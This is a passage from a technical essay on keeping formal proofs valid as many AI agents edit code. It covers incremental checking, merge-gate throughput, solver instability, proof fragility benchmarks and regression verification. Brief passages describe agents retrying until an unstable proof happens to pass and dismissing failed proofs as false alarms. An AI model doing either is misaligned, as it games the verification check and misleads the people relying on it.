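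Galois uses the tool SAW for that lowest link. SAW runs a C function on symbols instead of actual values, which turns the function into one large formula. A solver checks that the formula agrees with the specification. Only the function's inputs and results matter, so a programmer can rewrite the body and usually leave the proof alone. Programmers can also add a field to a data structure, as long as the field doesn't affect the verified computation. If they change a function's arguments or the state it keeps, somebody normally has to edit the proof, though most of these edits are small.

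Dodds (2022) explains in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* that Galois avoids writing specifications for internal functions where it can, because they are hard to write and code changes easily break them. Dafny relies on such specifications, so it rejected edit B until the helper `clean` had a contract. A tool like SAW would instead follow the call from `resolve` into `clean`.

However, SAW unrolls loops a fixed number of times, so it could only prove `resolve` safe for names with up to, say, ten parts. For HMAC, the engineers checked all 108 combinations of 6 hash functions, 3 key sizes and 6 message sizes in about ten minutes. A message can be 16,000 bytes long, and checking every length would have taken too long to repeat at every change. So they picked lengths that exercise every branch of the code and accepted that this falls short of a full proof.

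Dodds reports that proofs run in continuous integration generally have to finish in less than an hour, and often in less than 20 minutes. Large SAW proofs can take several hours, so his team splits them into pieces that run in parallel. The limit matters because a failed proof blocks a release, and programmers are likely to switch off a proof that keeps blocking them for no good reason.

Some small edits still needed an expert. In code that computes a mathematical function, a minor change may require a completely different argument for why the result is correct. In other cases the argument is the same but the solver no longer finds it. According to Dodds, fixing such proofs requires deep knowledge of both the code and the proof tool, which few teams have.

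Galois also tested the proofs by keeping a set of deliberately broken versions of the code and making sure that the proof failed on each one. For the file-saving program, such a test could delete the check for `..` from `resolve` and require the verifier to reject the result. After edit C, which weakened the definition of `Inside`, the verifier would accept this broken version, so the test would fail and expose the problem.

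Another Amazon project tried to get ordinary programmers to share the work. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how one engineer and two interns verified the memory safety of 171 functions in a C library in 24 weeks. They wrote the contracts in C, inside the code itself, so the library's ordinary tests also exercised them. The library's programmers later added 89 contracts of their own. But Chong and colleagues still listed long-term maintenance as an unsolved problem, and asked how proofs could be kept up to date with the code once the verification team had moved on.

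seL4 and s2n differ partly because they prove different things. s2n's HMAC proof uses a specification that the standard keeps fixed, while seL4's specification describes everything the kernel does and so changes with every new feature. The theorem about `resolve` is more like HMAC's, because the file-saving program could gain dozens of features without changing the rule "never write outside `/data`".

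### Infer

In *Continuous Reasoning*, O'Hearn (2018) named this way of working, in which formal reasoning keeps pace with a codebase as programmers change it. O'Hearn worked at Facebook on Infer, which examines tens of millions of lines of code and comments on proposed changes. Programmers don't write specifications for Infer. It looks for certain classes of bug, such as the use of a null pointer (one that refers to nothing) or two threads accessing the same memory at once in a way that can corrupt it.

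Infer can handle so much code because its analysis is compositional. It summarizes what each function needs and what it may return, and when it examines a caller, it uses the summary instead of rereading the function's body. Suppose an edit to the file-saving program makes its function `find_user` return null for unknown names. The new summary includes null as a possible result, so a compositional analysis can re-examine the functions that call `find_user` and report any that use the result without checking for null. It can skip functions that have no connection to `find_user`, and if the edit had left the summary unchanged, it could skip the callers too.

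A bug can still appear far from the code that causes it. In the cryptographic library OpenSSL, Infer found a null pointer that came from five function calls away, and its explanation had 61 steps.

Infer takes about 15 to 20 minutes to analyse a change, while analysing a whole app can take more than an hour. At first Infer ran overnight and the team sent programmers a list of bugs, but they fixed almost none of them. When the same analysis commented on changes during code review, programmers fixed more than 70% of the bugs. They explained that they already had the code in mind during review, and that the bug was usually their own. Switching tasks may not be a problem for agents, but late results still would be, because other agents might already have built on the faulty code.

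Chong and colleagues point out that tools like Infer are very good at finding bugs but do not show that a program meets a specification. Infer looks for particular kinds of bugs and can miss some of them, so a program may still contain bugs when Infer reports none. Its developers had planned to prove the absence of data races, but they gave that up when Facebook's Android programmers needed a working tool sooner. Infer also has no definition of `Inside`, so it could not prove the theorem about `resolve`.

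### Checking only what an edit affects

A verifier that uses contracts can save work in much the same way, and the result is still a proof. Leino and Wüstholz (2014), in *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment*, describe how they made Dafny re-check only what an edit could have affected. Dafny computes a checksum, a short number that in practice changes whenever its input does, for every function, method and contract. It then combines these into a dependency checksum:

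dep(x) = checksum of x itself, combined with dep(y) for every y that x uses directly.

The dependency checksum dep(y) covers everything that y uses, so if x uses y, a change to any of those things also changes dep(x). Dafny stores each verification result with its dependency checksum. After an edit, it recomputes the checksums and reuses the results whose checksums haven't changed.

Most edits affect few other proofs, because Dafny ignores the bodies of called methods when it verifies a caller. In the file-saving program, `save` calls `resolve`, so changing the body of `resolve` leaves the proof of `save` valid as long as the contract of `resolve` stays the same.

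| Edit | What Dafny must check |
|---|---|
| Reword a comment in `resolve` | nothing |
| A: `resolve` honours `..` | `resolve` |
| B: code moves to a helper | `clean` and `resolve` |
| C: `Inside` becomes a text-prefix test | `Inside` and everything that depends on it |
| D: add `export` | `export` |

Edit C changes one line and forces Dafny to re-check most of the program. The program still passes, but a gate that recorded how much Dafny had to re-check after each edit would at least show that this one changed something central.

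A system that reuses stored results can let a broken proof through if it overlooks a dependency, because the stored result may no longer hold. It must also tie each result to the versions of the verifier and solver that produced it, since a new version of either may give a different result. Rechecking every proof from scratch each night or week is a sensible safeguard.

How much a project gains depends on how its proofs are organised. seL4's developers separated the proofs that apply to every type of processor from those specific to one, but *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020) reports that they still had to recheck the shared proofs for each type. *The seL4 GitHub test suite* (Klein) explains that the automatic system reuses earlier results. One run of seL4's proofs in August 2025 still took three hours.

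### When two good changes conflict

So far, each edit has been checked against the version its author started from. When several agents work at once, that version may be out of date by the time an agent finishes.

Suppose that the file-saving program writes to disk only through a method called `write_file`, which accepts any path. One agent closes the gap that edit D exploited by adding a precondition, a condition that every caller must meet:

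```
method write_file(path, data)
  requires Inside("/data", path)
```

The only caller so far is `save`, which gets its path from `resolve`, so the verifier accepts the change. Meanwhile a second agent, starting from the same original version, adds the export feature:

```
method export(path)
{
  archive := pack_files();
  write_file(path, archive);
}
```

In the second agent's copy, `write_file` has no precondition, so the verifier accepts this change too. The two agents edited different lines, so a version control system such as Git will combine their work without reporting a conflict. But the verifier would reject the combined program, because `export` passes `write_file` a path that may be anywhere on the disk.

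The same thing can happen when one agent weakens what a function guarantees while another starts to rely on the old guarantee. In either case, a merge gate that accepts changes because each passed on its own can produce a program whose proof fails, so the gate must check the exact version the merge will produce. Stored results remain useful here. The new precondition changes the dependency checksum of `export`, so Dafny won't reuse the earlier result, but someone has to run it on the combined program.

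### How many changes a gate can handle

Checking the combined result means changes have to queue. The simplest gate adds one change to the current version, checks everything, and moves on to the next change. If a full check takes eight hours, the gate can run three a day. With seL4's three-hour check, it could run almost eight.

The obvious remedy is to check several changes together. Suppose that each change has a 5% chance of breaking a proof, independently of the others. A batch of n changes passes only if none of them breaks anything, so

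P(batch passes) = 0.95ⁿ.

A batch of 20 changes passes with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the gate sends back the whole batch when the check fails, a batch of n changes gets an average of n × 0.95ⁿ changes through per check.

| Changes per batch | Chance that the batch passes | Average accepted per day, with three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 77% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 60% | 18.0 |
| 20 | 36% | 21.5 |
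| 50 | 8% | 11.5 |

Twenty is already the best batch size, tied with 19. Larger batches fail so often that fewer changes get through, so this gate can't accept more than about 21 or 22 changes a day, however many the agents produce.

Finding the change that made a batch fail is also slow. The gate can check half the batch, then half of the half that fails, and so on, but with 20 changes this can take five more checks, or 40 hours. Conflicts between changes also make a batch more likely to fail. A batch of 20 contains 190 pairs, and if each pair has just a 0.1% chance of conflicting, the batch's chance of passing drops from 36% to about 30%.

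A project with plenty of computers can check all 20 changes separately in parallel, discard the ones that fail, and then check the rest together. The batch can then fail only if changes conflict with each other, so most batches should pass. But the project runs 21 full checks instead of one, and each change waits at least 16 hours. Meanwhile, the agents either stop or keep building on code that may be rejected.

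Some projects let the code change before they update the proof. seL4's system records which proof version matches each code version, so users can stay on a verified version while development continues. When the system falls behind, it tests only the most recent update. This keeps the queue short, but a failure may then have come from any of several changes.

Incremental checking helps much more. If the proofs affected by a typical change take ten minutes to check, the gate can check 144 changes a day, one at a time. At the same 5% failure rate, about 137 pass, and the gate sends back only the ones that fail.

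Ten minutes is realistic for small proofs. In the library that Chong and colleagues verified, the median proof took 88 seconds, and all the proofs ran in parallel. The system took another 359 seconds on average to start. With that delay, a gate that handled one change at a time could process only about 240 changes a day, even if the proofs took no time.

The weak point is changes like edit C and seL4's reply capabilities, which affect something that most of the proof depends on. If a fraction q of changes need the full eight hours, or 480 minutes, the average check takes

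(1 − q) × 10 + q × 480 minutes.

With one such change in a hundred, a check takes 14.7 minutes on average and the gate can run 98 checks a day. With one in twenty, the average rises to 33.5 minutes and the gate can run 43 checks a day, with 72% of its time going to these changes. Keeping central definitions stable may therefore speed up a gate more than a faster proof checker would.

None of this repairs a broken proof. At 144 changes a day, a 5% failure rate leaves about seven failures a day. Some will be real defects like edit A. But if the property still held in all seven cases, and each proof took two or three days to repair, as long as a small optimisation to seL4 took, keeping up would occupy 14 to 22 people.

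## Proof fragility: when the property holds but the proof fails

Proof fragility is the tendency of a proof to fail after a change that leaves the property true. Of the four edits to the file-saving program, only edit B, which moves the test for `..` into the helper `clean`, causes such a failure. Fragility creates repair work and makes real warnings harder to recognise, because a defect like edit A produces the same error.

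Dafny's rejection of edit B is predictable, since every new helper needs a contract. Other failures depend on details that programmers don't expect to matter. In an interactive prover, a proof step may refer to the structure of the code and stop applying when that structure changes. In an automated verifier, the solver searches using heuristics, so renaming or reordering code can make a proof that used to succeed quickly time out.

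### Proof steps that depend on the shape of the code

This Lean function returns the last digit of a number, which is the remainder after dividing by 10:

```
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
```

A proof that the result is below 10 might consist of two steps:

```
unfold lastDigit
simp [Nat.mod_lt]
```

The first step replaces the function's name with its body, so the goal becomes `n % 10 < 10`. The second simplifies the goal with a library fact, that a remainder is smaller than the divisor. Now suppose that an agent moves the body into a helper:

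```
def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
```

After the first step, the goal is now `helper n < 10`. It contains no remainder, so the library fact doesn't apply, and Lean stops with the error "simp made no progress". A proof that starts with a different step survives:

```
have h : lastDigit n = n % 10 := rfl
```

Here `rfl` makes Lean check that both sides compute to the same expression. Lean unfolds whatever definitions it needs, including the helper, so the step works before and after the edit. The rest of the proof can use `h` to replace `lastDigit n` with `n % 10`, and the remaining steps stay the same.

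The example is a simplified version of a case from Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* They built a benchmark, RefactorProof, to measure how often proofs break in this way. It starts from 185 tasks in VERINA, a collection of small Lean programs with specifications. Mandiga and Li rewrote the programs mechanically in up to five ways, and kept a rewritten program C′ only if Lean could prove that it agrees with the original program C:

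for every input x, C(x) = C′(x).

This left 458 variants. The specification and the old proof stayed byte-for-byte identical, and the old proof could not use the proof of equivalence. The property still holds for every variant on which the old proof fails.

A proof's survival rate is the share of the program's variants for which the proof still checks. The table gives this rate averaged over tasks, for the proofs that VERINA includes for 46 of the tasks and for proofs written by three language models that specialise in Lean.

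| Refactoring | Variants | Supplied proofs | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name | 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body to a helper | 178 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Swap operands, as in a + b to b + a | 50 | 18.2% | 54.5% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Invert an `if` and swap its branches | 32 | 66.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
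| Move the `else` branch to a helper | 18 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| All | 458 | 47.9% | 59.3% | 64.6% | 64.5% |

Every proof survives the first refactoring, which inflates the overall survival rates. If that refactoring is excluded, survival falls to 11.5% for the supplied proofs and to between 32.0% and 43.8% for the models' proofs.

The columns also cover different tasks, so Mandiga and Li compared each model's proofs with the supplied proofs on the 21 to 25 tasks that had both. The models' proofs survived more often, by 15.6 percentage points for DeepSeek, 18.8 for the larger Goedel model and 20.3 for the smaller one. All three 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, and the supplied proof did not have the higher overall survival rate on any task.

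However, these tasks are unusually simple. None of their programs is recursive, and the median program is one line long. Of the full set of 185 programs, 42% are recursive and the median length is six lines. VERINA's developers wrote their proofs to check the quality of the benchmark and had no reason to make them durable. The models are also weak by current standards. With five attempts per task, they proved only 14% to 16% of VERINA's tasks. The comparison is decent evidence that machine-written proofs need not be more fragile than human ones, but it doesn't show how fragile current agents' proofs would be on larger programs.

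No single style of proof survived every kind of rewrite. When Mandiga and Li moved code into helpers, proofs with an `rfl` step like the one above survived in all 6 tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other proofs. When they swapped operands or inverted conditions, `rfl` proofs survived in 0 of 3 tasks, while proofs that gave the function's definition to `simp` survived in 17 of 19. An `rfl` step restates the function's body, so it fails when the new body is equal to the old one but Lean can't show this by computation alone. The samples are very small, and prompting the models to begin with a particular tactic had no consistent effect.

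Edit B would disrupt a Lean proof more than any of these refactorings. It splits one loop into two, one that filters the parts of the name and one that joins them. Proving that the two versions agree for names of any length requires induction on the parts, which `rfl` doesn't do. Mandiga and Li's automatic search for proofs of equivalence had the same limitation. It succeeded for only 50 of 122 operand swaps, and nearly all of the failures were in recursive functions.

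### Solvers that depend on names and order

To prove a goal, the solver has to show that its negation contradicts the background facts in the query. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Verus, even a short loop that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers produces a query of about 6,000 lines.

Many of the background facts are general. For `resolve`, one might be that for every path p inside the root and every ordinary part s, the path p/s is also inside the root. This fact has infinitely many instances, so the solver has to select the useful ones. Usually, when an expression matching a certain pattern appears, the solver adds the instance for that expression. It returns "unknown" if it adds too few instances and runs out of time if it adds too many.

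The solver's choices depend partly on details that have no logical meaning. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that solvers typically break ties by the order in which declarations and assertions appear. Renaming or moving a function can change that order and make the search exponentially longer or shorter. In edit B, the proof could therefore pass with the name `clean` but time out with `keep_parts`.

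Researchers call this instability. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured it on 17,043 queries from six verification projects, most of them written in Dafny or F\*. For each query they made 60 variants by shuffling the assertions, 60 by renaming symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects whether the goal is true. If r is the share of variants that the solver proves within 60 seconds, the query is

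- unsolvable if r is below 5%,
- unstable if r is at least 5% but below 95%,
- stable if r is 95% or more.

A query also counts as unstable if the three kinds of change lead to different verdicts.

With the newest version of the Z3 solver at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The rate was highest, at 5.0%, in Komodo, a security monitor written in Dafny. Shuffling exposed the most instability. Changing the seed exposed the least, although tools such as Dafny had long relied on it to detect instability. The unstable share stayed about the same when Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit to 150 seconds.

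An instability rate of 2.6% sounds small, but one edit can change many queries. Suppose that an edit changes 20 queries, and that an unstable query fails half the time when an edit disturbs it. The chance that at least one query fails for no good reason is then

1 − (1 − 0.026 × 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 23%.

A gate that handles 144 changes a day would reject about 33 harmless ones. The estimate may be too high for small edits, because Mariposa scrambles a whole query and most edits disturb it less. But the six projects were finished, and their developers had probably already fixed the worst cases, so code under development may be less stable.

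Agents could make this worse by retrying. Suppose 10% of the equivalent ways to write a proof pass, and each attempt is independent. An agent that tries 20 has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of finding one that passes, and the gate will accept it. The next edit that disturbs the query then has a 90% chance of breaking the proof.

Stored results protect unstable proofs from unrelated edits, but a solver upgrade makes all those results outdated at once. In the Mariposa study, 285 queries went from stable to unstable between two versions of Z3 released less than a year apart. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 changes between those versions and traced 192 of the 285 to two small changes, both affecting how Z3 orders parts of a formula. More recently, when the Verus developers moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs began to fail in six projects that depend on Verus and in its own tests and standard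 library, according to Shah and colleagues.

### Making proofs less fragile

Careful proof writing greatly reduces instability. In the Mariposa study, only 4 of 1,755 queries were unstable in vWasm, a verified compiler. Its developers switched off the solver's non-linear arithmetic, limited how far it could unroll recursive functions, used few general facts and chose many of the patterns by hand. Few projects could do that much manual work, as Zhou and colleagues point out, though agents might reduce the effort.

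Giving the solver fewer facts is probably the most useful of these habits. In a later study, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attributed 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant facts. Their tool, Shake, removes facts that seem unrelated to the goal. With Z3, it reduced instability on the Mariposa queries by 29%.

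Verus includes fewer general facts by default than Dafny and lets programmers add more where they need them. In *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025) added 49 facts from Dafny's default set to four Verus projects. The proofs then needed 2% to 9% fewer assertions, which are lines that state an intermediate fact for the solver to prove and then use. But about 2% of functions took at least twice as long to verify, and the worst case took 19 times as long.

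Programmers can use different settings for different parts of a project. Verus can report which of the added facts a successful proof probably used, so Bai and colleagues suggest starting with a large set and then keeping only the facts it reports. If irrelevant facts cause most instability, removing them should also make the proof less likely to break at the next edit.

Zhou, Shah and colleagues describe a tool, *Cazamariposas*, that can often find the cause when a query is already unstable. It compares a variant of the query that passes with one that fails, and looks for general facts that the solver used too much or too little in the failing one. It then removes a suspect fact, or replaces it with the specific instances the proof needs, and tests whether the query has become stable. Removing a fact is safe because anything that follows from fewer assumptions also follows from more.

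The tool Cazamariposas repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects in Dafny, F\* and Verus. In 61% of the 615, a single general fact caused the instability. One Verus programmer had tried to stabilise a lemma by giving it its own query, but that didn't work. The tool traced the problem to an unrelated function from another package, and hiding that function's definition made the query stable. A programmer would have struggled to guess this, since the file imported 27 packages.

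Another approach is to rewrite every query into a standard order with standard names before the solver receives it. If all equivalent versions became identical, renaming and shuffling would have no effect. Amrollahi and colleagues proved that doing this perfectly is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem with no known efficient general method. Their approximate version made total running times more consistent on every set of queries they tried. Zhou and colleagues report that it reduced instability by 20% on one set of Mariposa queries but raised it by 76% on another and by 4% overall, so steadier running times evidently don't guarantee fewer unstable proofs.

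The most encouraging result comes from a change to Z3 itself. In 2025 Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, suggested that much instability comes from engineering problems that developers can fix, and not from a fundamental limit. A year later they found one. Z3 limits how long a chain of instances can get by giving each expression a depth. Suppose the limit is 3 and a query contains these facts:

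- f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0;
- for every x, f(x+1) > f(x), which adds 1 to the depth;
- for every x, f(x+2) > f(x), which adds 3.

Applying the second fact three times gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts f(3) < 0. This chain reaches f(2) at depth 2 and f(3) at depth 3, which is within the limit. But in the old version, whether the proof passed depended on the order of the search. If Z3 applied the third fact first, it reached f(2) at depth 3 and kept that depth even after finding the shorter route. f(3) would then have had depth 4, so Z3 stopped and returned "unknown".

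In *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) changed Z3 to record the smallest depth it finds. They tested the change on 55 of the most persistently unstable Mariposa queries, with 100 versions of each. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, and the number of queries that sometimes passed and sometimes returned "unknown" fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts hardly changed, from 1,813 to 1,779, so the conjecture has good support for "unknown" answers but little yet for timeouts, which are more common. Z3 has included the change since version 5.0, but projects on older versions must upgrade to benefit, which may break other proofs.

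Shah and colleagues conclude that existing remedies help but none fully solves the problem. Their solver, Sundance, is 38 times smaller than Z3 and uses few heuristics, which should make the causes of instability easier to control. They haven't yet shown that it is more stable. On Verus projects they hadn't used during development, it proved 90.2% of queries within a minute, compared with 99.8% for Z3.

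A merge gate can also test a proof for fragility before accepting it. It could run Mariposa on the queries that an edit changes and reject any that pass only sometimes. With 20 changed queries, 180 variants of each and one second per variant, this takes an hour of computing time, or about a minute on 60 processors. For Lean, an agent could write several proofs, try each on mechanical refactorings and keep the most durable. Mandiga and Li's data suggest this would be worthwhile. In 54% to 71% of the tasks for which a model had produced several valid proofs, depending on the model, the proofs differed in which refactorings they survived.

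The gate should record running times as well, because a query can pass every time and still be close to the limit. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, propose the coefficient of variation,

CV = standard deviation of the running time ÷ average running time.

The CV divides by the average so that slow queries don't look unstable merely because they are slow. Across 60,000 versions of queries, Evans and colleagues found that harder queries tend to have a higher CV. Their queries came from other kinds of verification tools and from a solver competition, so the pattern may not hold for Dafny or Verus. If it does, agents that let code grow more complex would make its proofs longer and less stable.

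### Breakage, repair effort and real defects

A proof that breaks often may still take little work to maintain. In Mandiga and Li's experiment, most proofs that broke when code moved into a helper needed only the helper's name. In the `lastDigit` example, changing `unfold lastDigit` to `unfold lastDigit helper` makes the rest of the proof work again. This kind of edit repaired 51 of the 54 eligible failures among the supplied proofs and 58 of 85 among the models' proofs. The supplied proofs broke more often but were easier to fix, so survival rates alone would be misleading about which proofs take less work to maintain. By contrast, the proof work for seL4's reply capabilities took about a person-year.

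Neither survival rates nor repair effort shows how often an edit makes the property false. RefactorProof and Mariposa can't measure this, because they use only changes that preserve the meaning of the program or query. Let d be the share of edits that make the property false, and b the share of harmless edits that break the proof. A sound checker rejects every edit of the first kind, so the share of failures that are real defects is

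d ÷ (d + (1 − d) × b).

Suppose 1% of edits introduce a defect. With b at 23%, as in the estimate above, only about 4% of failed proofs are caused by a real defect, so an agent that treats every failure as a false alarm would be right about 96% of the time. If the queries were as stable as vWasm's, the same calculation would give a b of about 2.3%, and 31% of failures would be real.

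## Regression verification: proving the new version against the old

Edit B broke the proof about `resolve`, although the function still returns the same path for every name. Instead of repairing the proof, an agent could prove that nothing has changed. Suppose that these two statements hold:

- for every name, Inside(root, old(name));
- for every name, new(name) = old(name).

Then Inside(root, new(name)) holds for every name, and the original proof can stay as it is.

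Regression verification means proving that a new version of a program agrees with the old one, wholly or in the respects that matter. Ofer Strichman and Benny Godlin proposed it for programs that have no specification. In *Regression Verification*, they argue that programmers of large systems can't realistically write formal specifications beyond simple assertions, because describing what code should do is often as hard as writing it. The previous version can serve as the specification instead. Godlin and Strichman (2013) add that the task splits naturally into smaller ones, and that loops and recursive functions come with a ready-made invariant, namely that the two versions agree so far.

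Regression verification can miss a bug that both versions share, as Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) acknowledge in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*. This matters less if somebody has verified the old version, because if the two versions agree, the new one also has the proved property. An equivalence check would also have stopped the follow-up to edit C, in which an agent deletes the test for `..` after the definition of `Inside` has become too weak to catch the deletion. It would do so because it compares the returned paths and doesn't use `Inside`.

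*When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (He, Yu and Cai, 2018) uses the term "regression verification" for a different method. It proves the property again for each version, but reuses summaries of how individual functions behave. This saved 31.4% of the verification time on 534 revisions of 89 Linux device drivers. Like Dafny's stored results, it makes re-proving faster without comparing the two versions.

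### What it means for two versions to agree

Some programs never stop on some inputs, so agreement between the two versions has several possible definitions. Let old(x) and new(x) be their outputs on input x.

- **Full equivalence:** for every x, either both versions halt and old(x) = new(x), or neither halts.
- **Partial equivalence:** for every x, if both versions halt, then old(x) = new(x).
- **Conditional equivalence:** for every x, if the old version halts and old(x) satisfies φ, then the new version halts and new(x) = old(x). Here φ is a property that marks the behaviour worth preserving.

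This definition of partial equivalence comes from *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008). *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a stronger condition, which requires the new version to halt and return the same output wherever the old version halts. The difference hardly matters for one edit to a program that always halts, but it becomes important over many edits.

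Edit B satisfies every definition, because both versions of `resolve` always halt and return the same path. Edit A is neither fully nor partially equivalent to the original, because the two versions return different paths for `ann/../bob.txt`.

Whether edit A is conditionally equivalent depends on φ. Suppose φ requires the path to be the one the user meant. The old version satisfies φ only when the name contains no `..`, and edit A returns the same paths for those names, so it passes. Passing is useful evidence that the agent hasn't changed the results for ordinary names, but the new version can still return anything, including `/etc/passwd`, for a name that contains `..`. If φ is `Inside(root, path)` instead, the old version satisfies it for every name, so the two versions must return the same path for every name, and edit A fails.

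| Definition of agreement | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | no | yes |
| Partial | no | yes |
| Conditional, φ = "the path is the one the user meant" | yes | yes |
| Conditional, φ = `Inside(root, path)` | no | yes |

The safe version of edit A, which does not climb above the root, gets the same four answers as the dangerous version. An equivalence check can detect that behaviour changed, but not whether the change is safe.

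All these definitions compare final outputs, which is enough for `resolve` because it only returns a path. But the whole file-saving program may run for months, writing files as requests arrive, and never produce a final output. For such programs, Godlin and Strichman define reactive equivalence and give a proof rule for it. Two versions are reactively equivalent if they produce the same sequence of outputs when given the same sequence of inputs.

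### Treating matching calls as the same unknown function

Godlin and Strichman illustrate their main rule with two functions that compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Here is a simplified version, where `%` gives the remainder after division and no input is negative:

```
gcd1(a, b) {
  if b == 0 { return a; }
  return gcd1(b, a % b);
}

gcd2(x, y) {
  if y > 0 { return gcd2(y, x % y); }
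  return x;
}
```

Each function calls itself an unknown number of times, so a solver can't simply follow every run to its end. The rule removes the recursive calls by replacing both with the same unknown function U:

```
gcd1(a, b) {
  if b == 0 { return a; }
  return U(b, a % b);
}

gcd2(x, y) {
  if y > 0 { return U(y, x % y); }
  return x;
}
```

The only constraint on U is that it returns equal results for equal arguments. When both functions receive the same inputs, a = x and b = y. If b is 0, both return a. If b is greater than 0, both return U(b, a % b), so their results are equal whatever U does. The rule then implies that the original functions are partially equivalent.

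The rule is justified by induction on how deeply the calls are nested, so it isn't circular, even though using the same U for both recursive calls assumes that the two functions agree. If a run makes no recursive calls, it doesn't use U, and the solver's check covers it directly. Suppose the functions agree on all runs nested up to n deep. A run nested n + 1 deep makes only calls for which they already agree, so U can stand in for those calls, and the check shows that the functions agree on this run too. The induction covers every run that stops, but a run that goes on forever may have no finite depth, so the rule establishes only partial equivalence.

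Godlin and Strichman have a second rule, which covers termination. It requires the two functions to be partially equivalent and to make matching calls under the same conditions with the same arguments. Here `gcd1` calls itself when b ≠ 0 and `gcd2` calls itself when y > 0. These conditions are equivalent for non-negative numbers, and both functions pass on the same pair of arguments. So we can conclude, without proving that either function halts, that on any input either both halt or neither does, and therefore that they are fully equivalent.

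The RVT tool applies the main rule to whole C programs. *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification* (Veitsman, 2016) describes how RVT turns every loop into a recursive function and matches the functions of the old program with those of the new one. It then checks each pair, starting with functions that call no others and moving up to their callers. Once RVT has proved that a pair agrees, it replaces calls to either function with the same unknown function, so it never has to analyze their code again. The effort therefore depends much more on the size of the change than on the size of the program.

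According to Godlin and Strichman, the rule can generally handle changes inside a function as long as they don't move code between loop iterations. One such change is inverting an `if` and swapping its branches, which broke some of the Lean proofs in Mandiga and Li's benchmark.

But the rule also misses many functions that do agree. Veitsman gives two examples:

- One version of the factorial function stops at n ≤ 1 and the other at n ≤ 0. For n = 1, the first returns 1 and the second returns 1 × U(0). The real function returns 1 for 0, but the solver doesn't know that about U.
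- Two functions add up the numbers from 1 to n, but the first adds two numbers per call. The solver has to compare n + (n − 1) + U(n − 2) with n + U(n − 1), and it can't tell that these are equal.

In the second example, expanding the call in the slower function once makes the two functions' calls match. Veitsman combined such expansions with a separate proof for the inputs on which either function stops early. Sayedoff and Strichman automated the search for a suitable expansion and extended the method to functions that call themselves in several places. The method still fails if, for example, one version adds up a list from the front and the other from the back, because no expansion will make their calls match.

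The basic rule can't handle edit B either. The helper `clean` has no counterpart in the old program, but a tool can easily fix that by copying the helper's code back into `resolve` before comparing. The harder problem is that edit B splits one loop into two. Godlin and Strichman list this among the refactorings their rules can't handle, since one recursive function becomes two. If the agent had left the loop in `resolve` and written a helper that tests one part of the name at a time, the rule would have worked.

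### Running both versions as one program

A product program combines two programs into one, which reduces statements about both to statements about a single program (Barthe, Crespo and Kunz, 2013). An ordinary verifier can then compare the two. The simplest product renames variables so that they don't clash, runs the old version and then the new one, and asserts that their results are equal.

This is sound but often difficult to prove. When the old loop has finished, the verifier knows only what its invariant says. To show that the results are equal, someone has to write invariants that describe exactly what each loop computes. *KestRel* (2024) therefore looks for a product that aligns similar parts of the two programs. Suppose that an agent has inverted the `if` in `resolve`. The aligned product takes one turn of each loop at a time:

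```
path1 := root;
path2 := root;
for each part of name, split at "/"
  invariant path1 == path2
{
  // old version
  if part is not "", "." or ".."
    { path1 := path1 + "/" + part; }

  // new version
  if part is "", "." or ".." { }
  else { path2 := path2 + "/" + part; }
}
assert path1 == path2;
```

The invariant is now trivial because it only has to state that both loops have computed the same thing so far, not what they compute. When the loops progress at different speeds, the product program can run them at different rates, for example two iterations of one for each iteration of the other, as *Relational Verification via Invariant-Guided Synchronization* (2019) suggests. That would suit the two functions that add up numbers.

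Edit B takes more thought. The product can align the old loop with the first new loop, the one in `clean` that collects the parts to keep. The invariant is then

path1 == the root followed by the parts kept so far.

The second new loop joins the root and the kept parts, so it ends with the same path. The proof works, but an agent has to find this invariant. Repairing the original proof took only a one-line contract for `clean`. For a function as simple as `resolve`, proving the property again is easier than proving that nothing changed. Regression verification is more attractive when the original proof took a lot of work, as it did for seL4, and the edit is small.

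Comparing two versions can be useful even when their results differ. Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2013) use mutual summaries, which can express relations other than equality between the results of two functions, for example that the new result is never larger than the old one. They treat termination separately, with conditions under which one version halts whenever the other does.

### Contracts for the old version only

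In many edits an agent means to change one part of a function's output and leave the rest alone. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function `shrink`, which should trim a box by 2 in each direction. The old version forgets the height:

| Version | Width it returns | Height it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Old `shrink` | width − 2 | height |
| New `shrink` | width − 2 | height − 2 |

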